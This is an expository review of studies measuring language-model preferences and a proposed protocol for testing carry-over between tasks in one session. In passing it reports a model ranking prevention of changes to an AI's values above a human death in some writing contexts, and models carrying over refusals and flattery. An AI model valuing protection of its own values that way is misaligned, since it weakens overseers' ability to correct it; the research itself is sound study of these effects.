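In Fan and colleagues' shortest exams, models scored slightly higher on average when the questions shared one token budget than when each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the same total. With five questions, the shared exam scored 2.6 points higher on average, though only four of the seven models did better. A model with only a few questions can use tokens left over from an easy one to finish a hard one. With ten questions, the shared exam scored 0.4 points lower. With twenty, it scored 5 points lower, and all seven models did worse.

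Putting survey questions together can also help a model predict how people will answer. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models simulate respondents who rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. For each part of the population, they measured the average distance the model's ratings would have to move to match the spread of real ratings. For Llama-3.3-70B, this distance was 14.7 points in fresh contexts, 14.2 in sequential sessions and 13.6 in batteries. Compared with fresh contexts, batteries gave a closer match for eight of the ten models, and sequential sessions gave one for nine. Predictions for individual people improved much less. Llama's average error fell from 17.9 to 17.7 points when it answered the questions as a battery.

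The people in the original survey also answered many questions in one sitting, so a closer match to their answers is not evidence that a model treats the questions independently. Carry-over from earlier questions may even have contributed to the improvement.

*SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses carry-over on purpose. Its method gives a model a real person's background and some of that person's answers, and asks it to predict other answers. The method groups related questions into one prompt and starts with those that seem easiest. For example, if the model correctly predicts that religion is important to someone, that answer can help it predict the person's view of same-sex marriage.

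Li and colleagues tested four models on four large surveys, with one, two or three known answers as references for each question. Compared with asking one question per prompt, their method improved accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations and cut prompt tokens by about 58% on average. The accuracy gains were moderate. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 48.6% to 54.5% on a British survey with one reference per question.

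The improvement from asking questions together could come from the extra information about the person, from the model's own earlier predictions, or from both, and the comparison doesn't separate them. With one reference per question, a batch of eight questions gives the model eight known answers to use for every prediction, while a question asked alone gives it only one. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they grouped questions at random instead of by topic and when they shuffled the order, so the benefit depends on which questions share a prompt and in what order.

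## How stable the measured preferences of models are

Other tasks in a conversation can change a model's answer, but its answers can also vary when each question is asked in a fresh context. If these baseline answers change with the wording of the question or the required form of reply, a difference between the baseline and the session may not be caused by the session.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

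Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by forced choice. They show the model two options and tell it to answer "A" or "B". They ask about each pair in both orders and repeat the question several times. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, so asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 24,500 calls.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each option i a rating θi, and the probability of choosing option i over option j is

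P(i over j) = e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj)

Only the gap between two ratings matters, so researchers can set one of them to zero. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing each option, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-rated one.

Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over summarizing an article 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), and summarizing over debugging a program 67% of the time (2 to 1). If debugging has a rating of 0, summarizing gets 0.69 and the poem gets 1.79. The odds multiply, so the model should choose the poem over debugging at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

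Now suppose the model chooses the poem over debugging only 60% of the time. No set of ratings can match all three figures, so the usual method is to pick the ratings that make the observed choices most probable. If each pair is compared equally often, those ratings are 0.87 for the poem and 0.27 for summarizing.

| Choice | Observed | Predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Poem over summary | 75% | 65% |
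| Summary over debugging | 67% | 57% |
| Poem over debugging | 60% | 70% |

The fit still ranks the poem first and debugging last, even though every prediction is off by about 10 points. A fitted ranking alone therefore doesn't show that the model itself has a ranking. Researchers also need to check how well the ratings predict choices, preferably choices they left out of the fit.

### Coherence, repeatability and stability

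A model's choices are coherent if they fit one ranking. They are repeatable if the model gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt again. They are stable if irrelevant changes, such as a new wording, make no difference. A model can have any of these properties without the others.

| How a model chooses | Coherent? | Repeatable? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ratings 1.79, 0.69 and 0 under every wording | Yes | Partly | Yes |
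| Always picks the poem over the summary, the summary over debugging, and debugging over the poem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always follows one ranking under one wording and the reverse under another | Yes, within each wording | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement about whether models have preferences comes from treating evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another.

### Coherent choices among 500 outcomes

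In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent values and that these are more coherent in larger models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A program selected the most informative pairs, since asking about all 124,750 would have been expensive.

Instead of Bradley–Terry ratings, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

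P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A large spread means that the model's choices about that outcome are erratic.

For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The fitted utilities predicted new choices better in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

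Mazeika and colleagues sampled each choice independently, so a model couldn't become consistent by copying its earlier answers. But the wide range of outcomes makes coherence easier. A model that only ranks saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, will avoid many cycles. Consistent choices between similar outcomes would be stronger evidence of coherent preferences.

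The utilities also remained stable under translation into seven languages, new option labels and unrelated text before the question. These checks change the form of the prompt, but the model is still answering a bare question about what it prefers.

### Changing what the model is writing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also in a neutral version with no writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

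In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found significant differences in 37% of 300 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Even on the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, 31% of tests showed a significant difference.

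The researchers also reworded the question and varied the temperature for Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) for the writing task. This is good evidence that the writing task mattered more than wording or temperature for Llama, but weaker evidence about models in general, because the researchers picked Llama as the most context-sensitive of their open-weight models. The percentages measure how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was.

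A second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 across contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them in the neutral version.

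Exchange rates were less stable than ranks. If preventing a death has a utility of 6 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 3, the exchange rate between them is 2. Trhlik and colleagues calculated such rates for all pairs of outcomes. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread is sampling noise, since the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

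These results cast doubt on claims that a model values one group's lives at a fixed multiple of another's. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted utilities that rise with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest shift in utility can produce a large change in that ratio.

But the writing task might be a relevant change. A person who asks for a Reddit post probably wants something that suits Reddit, and a model with fixed preferences could still choose differently on that person's behalf. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. Their experiments do show that a model's answers to bare questions can be a poor guide to the detailed choices it makes while doing a job.

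### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Fitting a single ranking to a model's choices treats contradictions between them as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the contradictions may instead arise because the model switches between several rankings, each coherent on its own.

Suppose a model follows each of three rankings a third of the time: poem > summary > debugging, summary > debugging > poem, and debugging > poem > summary. It will choose the poem over the summary two thirds of the time, and likewise the summary over debugging and debugging over the poem. These combined preferences form a cycle, although each ranking the model follows is coherent. Fitting a single set of Bradley–Terry ratings would give all three tasks the same rating, wrongly suggesting that the model is indifferent between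 them.

Chawla and colleagues collected choices from seven open-weight models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. They first tested strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. The poem example with 75%, 67% and 60% violates this by 15 points. The models violated the condition more than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and option order fixed.

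Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices if the noise has the same distribution for every item. They apply this to the model in *Utility Engineering*, but that model lets the spread of the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Under the model's formula, A is chosen over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C only 74%. A single ranking with unequal noise can therefore break the condition too.

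A single ranking can't produce a cycle in which the model chooses each option over the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, the executive more often than an old woman, and the old woman more often than the athlete. Cycles like this are better evidence for several rankings than the general test is.

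The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which ranking k applies with probability πk:

P(i over j) = π1 × P1(i over j) + … + πK × PK(i over j)

Under each ranking, the model also has some chance of choosing at random. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 2 if the model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 if it uses one 90% of the time and the other 10%.

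| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The mixture often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. But it also took about two rankings to describe how GPT-OSS 20B compared cities by population, and almost five for OLMo 3 7B. Population is a matter of fact, so these rankings can't reflect different sets of values. They probably come from different guesses or rules of thumb, and the same could be true of some of the moral rankings. The method also became less reliable with five rankings in tests on simulated data, so the highest counts are uncertain.

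If a model that switches between rankings picks one per conversation, its answers would be coherent within each session but conflict across sessions. If it picks again for every answer, the conflicts would appear within a session. A coherent session wouldn't be enough to show that the model had kept to one ranking, because a model can also become coherent by repeating its earlier answers.

### Prices that contradict choices

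The way a researcher asks for a preference can matter as much as the context. Models, like people, sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. An experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 to choose between paired gambles and, in separate calls, to name a selling price for each gamble. Each of the 28 pairs had a safer gamble with a good chance of a small prize and a riskier one with a small chance of a large prize.

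Let c be the share of choices that favor the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons that put it higher. Two answers drawn at random contradict each other with probability

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, that is 59%. At the lowest reasoning settings, the models contradicted themselves in 48% of cases on average, about as often as coin flips would, but the contradictions went mostly one way. The models chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher in 39% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%. At the highest reasoning settings, these figures fell to 25% and 5%.

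The difference between the two kinds of contradiction equals c − v, so the models favored the safer gamble about 29 points more often when choosing than when pricing, and 20 points more often with more reasoning. The difference would be close to zero if choices and prices were equally noisy readings of one preference. Noisier prices could explain part of it, but a more likely explanation, familiar from research on people, is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

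Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that a model's answers can conflict even when both questions are about money. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some prompts asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

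Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $250, and up to $300 for flight Y, which costs $200. Buying X would leave the person $150 better off and buying Y $100, so Y's price would have to fall by $50 to make the two flights equally good. If the model's average answer to a direct question about this price change is −$90, no single set of values can explain both kinds of answer.

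Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this sort, especially between the two types of question. They compared averages over repeated calls, so random variation can't be the main cause. Their test assumes that each extra dollar spent reduces the person's utility by the same amount, which is reasonable for moderate prices. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result is better evidence about how reliable the numbers are than about what the models themselves prefer.

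### Response format and pairs of tasks

The format of the reply can change the ratings. An experimenter gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairwise choices among twelve tasks, including designing a deep-sea creature, writing a guide to making a deadly opioid, and doing nothing. In one version the models replied freely, and in the other they had to return one of the two options in a structured format. The experimenter set the rating of "do nothing" to zero.

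Both models rated the same tasks above and below zero in both formats, but some ratings differed in size by more than sampling error could explain. The models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely, but had to pick one in the structured format. A forced choice between two tasks that a model would refuse to do may be weak evidence of its preferences. The models never had to do the tasks, so these are stated preferences.

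When each option in the structured format was a sequence of two tasks, its rating tended to rise with the sum of the two tasks' individual ratings, but only loosely. Haiku rated "do nothing" below many single tasks yet above sequences of those same tasks. These ratings can be consistent, because a model could enjoy one task and still prefer doing nothing to doing two. Bradley–Terry ratings measure how reliably a model picks one option over another, so they needn't add up even for a model whose choices are perfectly consistent.

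### Models that calculate the answer

Some newer models are almost perfectly stable when they choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, between runs of the same prompt and how far it moved when they changed the setup.

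| Model | Repeated runs | Order of options | Reply format | Sure amounts shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by these numbers, which measure how much the answers moved, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Its answers shifted most when the eleven sure amounts were shown in one context instead of separately, a change that also affects people's choices in lists. The other three models gave the same certainty equivalent either way.

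Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that many newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and pick the larger number. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Among the full-size GPT models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.49 in GPT-5.6; about 9.5 indicates no aversion to risk. Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

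A model that always maximizes expected value satisfies the independence axiom, so Holt's objection to the RIS wouldn't apply to its choices between gambles. But the model may be less stable in choices with nothing to calculate, such as whether to write a poem or debug a program. A model's attitude to risk can also vary between gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the expected prize was $10, but gave up about 8% of the expected prize for certainty when it was $10 million. It was also strongly cautious about a pension fund's investments.

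The researchers compared older and newer models across a wider set of scenarios, but they put every bet in a fresh context. Those results therefore can't show what the same models would do in a session where one bet counts.

The benchmark also shows how refusals can distort a ranking. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so often. In one scenario about how many decisions an AI could make without review, Claude refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Dropping the refusals and fitting a ranking to the remaining answers would have hidden this effect of option order.

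### Separating preferences from mistakes

A choice that contradicts a model's other choices may be a mistake. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate preferences and mistakes together. In a one-off decision, their model gives option a the probability

(1 − ε) × e^(βU(a)) / (sum of e^(βU) over all options) + ε / (number of options)

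Here U is the utility of an option, β is how reliably the model picks better options, and ε is how often it picks at random. For games with several rounds, the formula also includes terms for short-sighted planning and for repeating the previous move.

Preferences and mistakes can be hard to tell apart. If a model chooses the generous one of two options 70% of the time, it may have a weak preference and never choose at random, or it may have an overwhelming preference and choose at random 60% of the time (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Varying the stakes helps because a weak preference should become more decisive as the difference between the options grows, while random choices stay just as common. Abels and colleagues varied the stakes widely but say that their estimates still don't uniquely separate the strength of a preference from the rate of random choices.

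Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each took fifteen economic choice tests, such as dividing money with another person or paying to retire emission permits. Each model also played three games with a scripted partner, in which the two could contribute to a common good, avert a shared loss or use up a shared resource.

In the choice tests, all three models weighted their own and the partner's earnings about equally, so they would give up one token if the partner gained more than one. In the games, they put almost no weight on the partner's earnings and less weight on the environment than in the choice tests. The differences persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

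Behavior in one game helped predict behavior in another, which supports using the games to measure preferences. Estimates from a different game usually predicted a model's choices at least as well as assuming that it perfectly pursued the priorities in its instructions. However, the games did not necessarily reveal real preferences while the tests measured only stated ones. The tokens were imaginary in both, the partner in the games was a script, and a game may simply prompt a model to play for points.

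What a model says about its values in general can also differ from what its choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly, even though its pairwise choices imply that it does. Those choices were also hypothetical, so both kinds of answer are stated preferences.

### Noisy measurement or construction

These findings may mean that a model has preferences and each method measures them with error, or that the model has no settled preference until it constructs one in response to the role, format and purpose in the prompt. Psychologists have long had the same disagreement about people.

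If random error causes the contradictions, they should fade as researchers average more answers, and they should go in both directions equally often. Neither happens in the price experiments or the country rankings. In the rankings, when writing a video blog script, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries than they did on average, and in the neutral version they leaned more towards richer ones.

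Systematic differences between prices and choices don't prove that models construct their preferences when asked, though. A thermometer in the sun reads too high every time, but the air still has a temperature. Asking for prices might likewise bias every model towards gambles with large prizes by a similar amount. A researcher could then estimate that bias on some gambles, subtract it from the prices of new ones, and check whether the corrected prices give the same ranking as choices. A match would favor a fixed preference measured with bias. If every new setting needed its own ranking, construction would be the better explanation.

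The same test works across contexts. A researcher can fit ratings to a model's choices in one context, then use them to predict new choices in both that context and another. If the predictions are about equally accurate, the preference is stable for practical purposes. If they are much less accurate in the second context, the ratings apply only to the first.

On present evidence, stability probably depends on how fine a preference the researcher wants to measure. Models rank very different outcomes in much the same order across contexts, which is hard to explain if they construct all their preferences on the spot. Their rankings of similar outcomes and their exchange rates change much more. An experimenter who wants a stable baseline for an RIS session should therefore start with pairs of tasks for which the model's choice probability barely changes across wordings, formats and contexts.

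## A protocol for testing whether a model treats tasks as independent

Once an experimenter has found choices that a model makes similarly across wordings and formats, its single-task baseline is easy to measure. A program can ask the same question in a thousand fresh contexts, so that no answer affects a later one.

The main reason to run a random incentive system (RIS) with people is to get many answers from the same respondent. A model doesn't need an RIS for this, because separate questions can each be asked in a fresh context, and every context uses the same weights and so counts as the same respondent.

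Running many tasks in one session can still be worthwhile, because it saves tokens and because people use models in long conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that 36% of turns in real multi-turn conversations are largely self-contained, so people often ask for new things without starting a new conversation. In one of its examples, a user asks a model to switch to a different plotting method, and the model introduces a bug by keeping a setting from the old one. Without its previous reply in the context, the model writes correct code. Researchers may also want to study this kind of carry-over itself.

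### The five arms

Suppose the choice of interest, called the target, is between sorting 20 words alphabetically, which is the safe option, and letting a coin toss decide whether the model sorts 5 words or 35. In a full session, the target is the last of ten similar choices about different kinds of work. A choice counts if the program then has the model do the work it picked.

The protocol has five arms, or versions of the experiment.

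| Arm | What is in the context before the target | What the prompt says about scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alone | Nothing | This choice counts |
| 2. Named target | Nine other choices and the model's answers | Only choice 10 counts |
| 3. Random draw | Nine other choices and the model's answers | One of the ten choices, drawn at random at the end, counts |
| 4. No scoring | Nine other choices and the model's answers | Nothing |
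| 5. Reversed answers | Nine other choices, with each of the model's answers switched to the other option | The same as in the random-draw arm |

The protocol draws on existing methods. The first three arms follow Brown and Healy, whose framed control corresponds to the named-target arm. *Artificial Effort* and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* both compared prompts with and without payment. The reversed-answers arm adapts Kang's forced-branch method, in which a program writes the model's earlier answer into the conversation. The protocol doesn't need the repeated task at the end of a validated RIS, because the program can give the model the target again in a fresh context.

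No published study appears to have run all five arms on a language model, or even to have compared a model's choices under a random draw with its choices in a single task that is certain to count. Research on language models does use random draws, but to pay human participants. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which uses language models to predict how individuals decide, drew one of nine tasks at random and paid a £3 bonus to the 50 participants who had done best on it.

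### What the comparisons isolate

The shares in this table are invented to show how the comparisons work.

| Comparison | Share choosing the safe option | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target minus alone | 62% − 70% | −8 points | The other choices and answers are in the context |
| Random draw minus named target | 55% − 62% | −7 points | The target has a one-in-ten chance of counting instead of counting for certain |
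| Random draw minus no scoring | 55% − 56% | −1 point | The prompt mentions scoring |

Here, adding the other choices makes the model 8 percentage points less likely to choose the safe option, even when the prompt says that only the target counts. Replacing that certainty with a random draw lowers the share of safe choices by another 7 points. A researcher who ran only the alone and random-draw arms would find a 15-point gap and might attribute all of it to the random draw.

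The model also chooses almost the same way under a random draw as with no scoring, so a one-in-ten chance of counting seems to make no difference to its choices. Scoring does seem to have some effect, though, because the model chooses the safe option 6 points more often when the prompt names the target as the choice that counts.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p1 and p2 at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

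7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

sessions in each arm. For 62% and 55%, this is 7.85 × 0.4831 / 0.0049, or about 774, so 780 sessions per arm would be enough. The 8-point difference needs about 550. A researcher who makes four comparisons and corrects for that needs about 1,100 to detect the 7-point difference.

Showing that two arms are the same takes more data. With 780 sessions in each arm, the 95% interval for the 1-point difference between the random-draw and no-scoring arms runs from about −6 to 4. Even if the true difference is zero, the researcher needs about 1,700 sessions per arm for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

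The alone arm needs only one call per wording if the program can read the model's token probabilities and the answer is a single letter. The session arms still need many runs because the earlier answers vary.

### Expected results and other explanations

Existing results suggest that the effect of scoring depends on whether the target is an exercise or a choice. Offering money barely changed accuracy in *Artificial Effort*, so the random-draw and no-scoring arms might match if the target were a puzzle with one correct answer. Choices seem more sensitive to consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models that the tokens they won would have a consequence, such as determining how many extra processor cores a model would get. Eight of the nine responded to at least one such consequence. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a significant change, and in 18 of those the models became more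 cautious. These experiments had no random draw, so they can't show whether a small chance of such a consequence would matter.

The difference between the named-target and alone arms combines two effects, because in the named-target arm the model has both read nine other choices and answered them. To separate these effects, the program can replace the nine answers with a neutral word. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did this with about 3,000 recorded conversations, changing each of the model's earlier replies to "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last reply again. That also made the conversations much shorter, so the researchers had to test whether length explained the results. Replacing single-letter answers hardly changes the length.

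Naming the target choice may also affect the model's answer by drawing attention to that choice. A researcher can check this by naming choice 10 in every session and changing only its chance of counting, say from 10% to 50% to 100%. If the answers don't change with the odds, the naming probably caused the difference.

The model may also answer the first nine choices differently when the prompt says that they don't count, and so reach the target with different answers in its context. Sadiraj and Sun's bargaining experiment had this problem, which is hard to solve with people. With a model, the program can copy the first nine answers from a random-draw session into a named-target session and ask only for the last one.

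The announcement might affect the model's choice even when there are no earlier choices. To test this, the researcher can put the target first in a sequential session. The model's context then contains only the announcement and the target, so any difference from the alone arm must come from the announcement.

Multiplying the prizes to make up for a small chance of payment could make a model's choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports that Qwen's average score on the CCEI, a measure of consistency, fell from 0.932 to 0.899 to 0.802 for choices about risk as the stakes were multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000.

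### Whether the answers in a session are linked

Averages can miss links between answers, so the researcher also needs to test pairs of answers. When a model answers choices 9 and 10 in fresh contexts, its answers are independent draws. If it picks the safe option 60% of the time in choice 9 and 55% in choice 10, both answers will be safe 33% of the time (0.6 × 0.55). For sessions, the researcher multiplies the two shares observed in the session arm and compares the product with how often both answers were safe in the same session. With 780 sessions, this test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

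The correlation between successive choices can be negative. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, with stated probabilities, and showed them their previous choices. When the probabilities were equal, five of the models picked each letter close to half the time, but they switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. Independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of the 48. The averages alone would have suggested that these models were choosing at random.

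A positive correlation between consecutive replies may come from the questions instead of carry-over. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models repeat behaviors such as refusing a request. It added the probability of refusing right after a refusal to the probability of complying right after complying. If each reply is independent of the previous one, the two probabilities add up to 1. Across three models and six sets of questions on refusals, factual errors and flattery, the sum averaged 1.31. It was highest for refusals, at almost 1.6.

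However, Simhi and colleagues sorted the questions so that similar ones were next to each other. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, and answers each in a fresh context. If half the requests are dangerous and come in one block, the sum is about 1.64, even though no reply affects another. The pattern weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions. They think changing the topic reduces carry-over, but this would also happen if the sorting had caused much of the pattern.

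They also compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after different earlier replies. The sums then ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 and averaged about 1.10. This is better evidence of carry-over, but they always used the model's most likely token, so its previous reply could differ only if the text before it differed. That text might have changed both replies.

### A role can look like repetition

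Even if every session contains the same questions, a correlation between answers doesn't prove that one answer caused another. Suppose a model begins each session by writing a short plan. In half the sessions the plan is cautious and the model picks the safe option 80% of the time, and in the other half the plan is bold and it does so 30% of the time. Across all sessions, it picks the safe option 55% of the time on each question.

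If this model just picked the safe option, it is probably in a cautious session, so it picks the safe option again 66% of the time. After a risky choice, it picks the safe option 41% of the time. The two answers are correlated because both depend on the plan, so changing the first answer would not affect the second. But a model with no plan that repeated its previous answer about a quarter of the time would produce the same percentages.

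The reversed-answers arm can distinguish these models. In this arm, the program takes the transcript of a random-draw session, keeps the plan, reverses the earlier answers and presents the target again. The table shows the expected share of safe choices in a session with only one earlier choice.

| Original earlier answer | Random draw | Reversed answers, if the model repeats itself | Reversed answers, if the model follows its plan |
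|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 66% | 41% | 66% |
| Risky | 41% | 66% | 41% |
| All sessions | 55% | 52% | 55% |

The researcher has to compare sessions separately for each original answer. Repetition changes the share by 25 points in each row, but in opposite directions, so the average over all sessions falls by less than 3 points. With nine earlier choices, the researcher can group sessions by how many of those answers were safe.

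A plan can link answers across tasks only if it stays in the context. If the prompts are identical and each earlier reply is a single letter, any correlation between answers must come from those letters. Private reasoning may not change this. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 ignores its reasoning from earlier rounds of a conversation. A shared plan is more likely in a battery, where the model can reason about all ten choices before answering any.

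A model might also continue as if it were a cautious character because its context contains several safe answers. Those answers would then have caused the later choice, so reversing them should change it. The test is less clear when the plan includes "I will always take the certain option", because the reversed answers contradict it and the model may react to the contradiction itself. Reversing only one answer would make the contradiction less obvious, but would probably also have a smaller effect.

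### Choosing the targets and the sample

Foster wrote each question in twelve versions to balance out the effects of labels and positions, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the options, and both orders. In one game, Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies, but averaging across the versions showed an even split between the options. Researchers should therefore look at the answers to each version before averaging them.

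Each arm should use the same versions equally often. With 780 sessions and twelve versions, each version of the target gets 65 sessions. The program should also pick the version of each choice within a session independently. If it instead lists the safe option first throughout half the sessions and last throughout the other half, a model that always picks the first option will give ten safe answers in each session of the first half and ten risky ones in each session of the second. The joint test will then find a perfect correlation that is not caused by carry-over.

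Before the main experiment, the researcher should try each candidate target perhaps 40 times per version in fresh contexts and drop those that nearly always get the same answer. Kang's results suggest that a nearly certain answer can hide a moderate effect of the other tasks. Many candidates may fail this check. When Foster told models to pick one letter with probability one third and the other with probability two thirds, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter.

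If a model always sorts the 20 words, the researcher can raise the number to 25 or 30 until the model sometimes prefers the coin toss. Some models may switch abruptly from always choosing one option to always choosing the other. For these, the researcher can find the number of words at which the model switches and compare that number across arms.

Answers from this trial run shouldn't also serve as data for the alone arm. Some targets pass only because their shares fell in the right range by chance, so their shares will tend to be more extreme in new data. The remaining targets are also choices where the model was undecided, which are probably easier to influence than choices where it has a clear preference.

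A thousand sessions with one target provide a lot of evidence about that target but little about the model in general. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) similarly counts repeated requests as responses, not as independent questions. It also tested whether keeping one earlier exchange in the context changes a model's accuracy. Accuracy fell by 20 points for one model and rose by about 6 for two others, but with only 31 to 46 cases per model, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

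For the same total number of sessions, testing more targets gives a more precise estimate of the average difference between two arms. Suppose the true difference varies across targets with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher runs 780 sessions per arm on one target, the standard error is about 2.5 points for that target but 10.3 points as an estimate for targets of this kind. If she instead runs 26 sessions per arm on each of 30 targets, the standard error of the average difference is only 3.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 7 points, she would need about 46 targets with 26 sessions per arm on each, or roughly 1,200 sessions per arm. She should analyze the results by target instead of treating each session as an independent observation.

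The computer settings, including batch size, also need to match between single tasks and sessions. In a software check, Kang found that a model's sampled answers matched its calculated probabilities when it processed one prompt at a time, but not when it processed larger batches. If single tasks ran in large batches and sessions ran one at a time, the researcher could mistake this distortion for an effect of the session.

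### What the model knows about the experiment

The program should do what the prompt promises. In the first three arms, that only means having the model sort some words or do a similar task. Breaking the promise wouldn't affect the current experiment, but papers about experiments may end up in training data. If researchers often lie to models, later models may learn to disregard such promises.

Being honest with the model is harder in the reversed-answers arm, because the context contains answers that the model never gave, and it might notice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on eight models by asking them after a conversation whether someone had inserted any of their earlier text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) told models there was a 50% chance that the beginning of their response was "pre-written by researchers".

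A similar warning would be true here if the program assigned sessions to the random-draw and reversed-answers arms with equal probability and put the same warning in both. The researcher would also need random-draw sessions without the warning to compare with the other arms. The warning may make the model rely less on its earlier answers, so this version could underestimate carry-over in ordinary sessions.

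The researcher also needs to check whether the model understood the scoring rule. The program can copy a finished session and ask the model, in the copy, which choices could have counted and how likely each one was, so the questions can't affect the original answers. But a model may answer correctly and still not act on the rule. Foster read 48 replies in which three models had correctly worked out how likely they should be to play each of two moves in a game. In all 48, the model then argued for one move instead of choosing at random.

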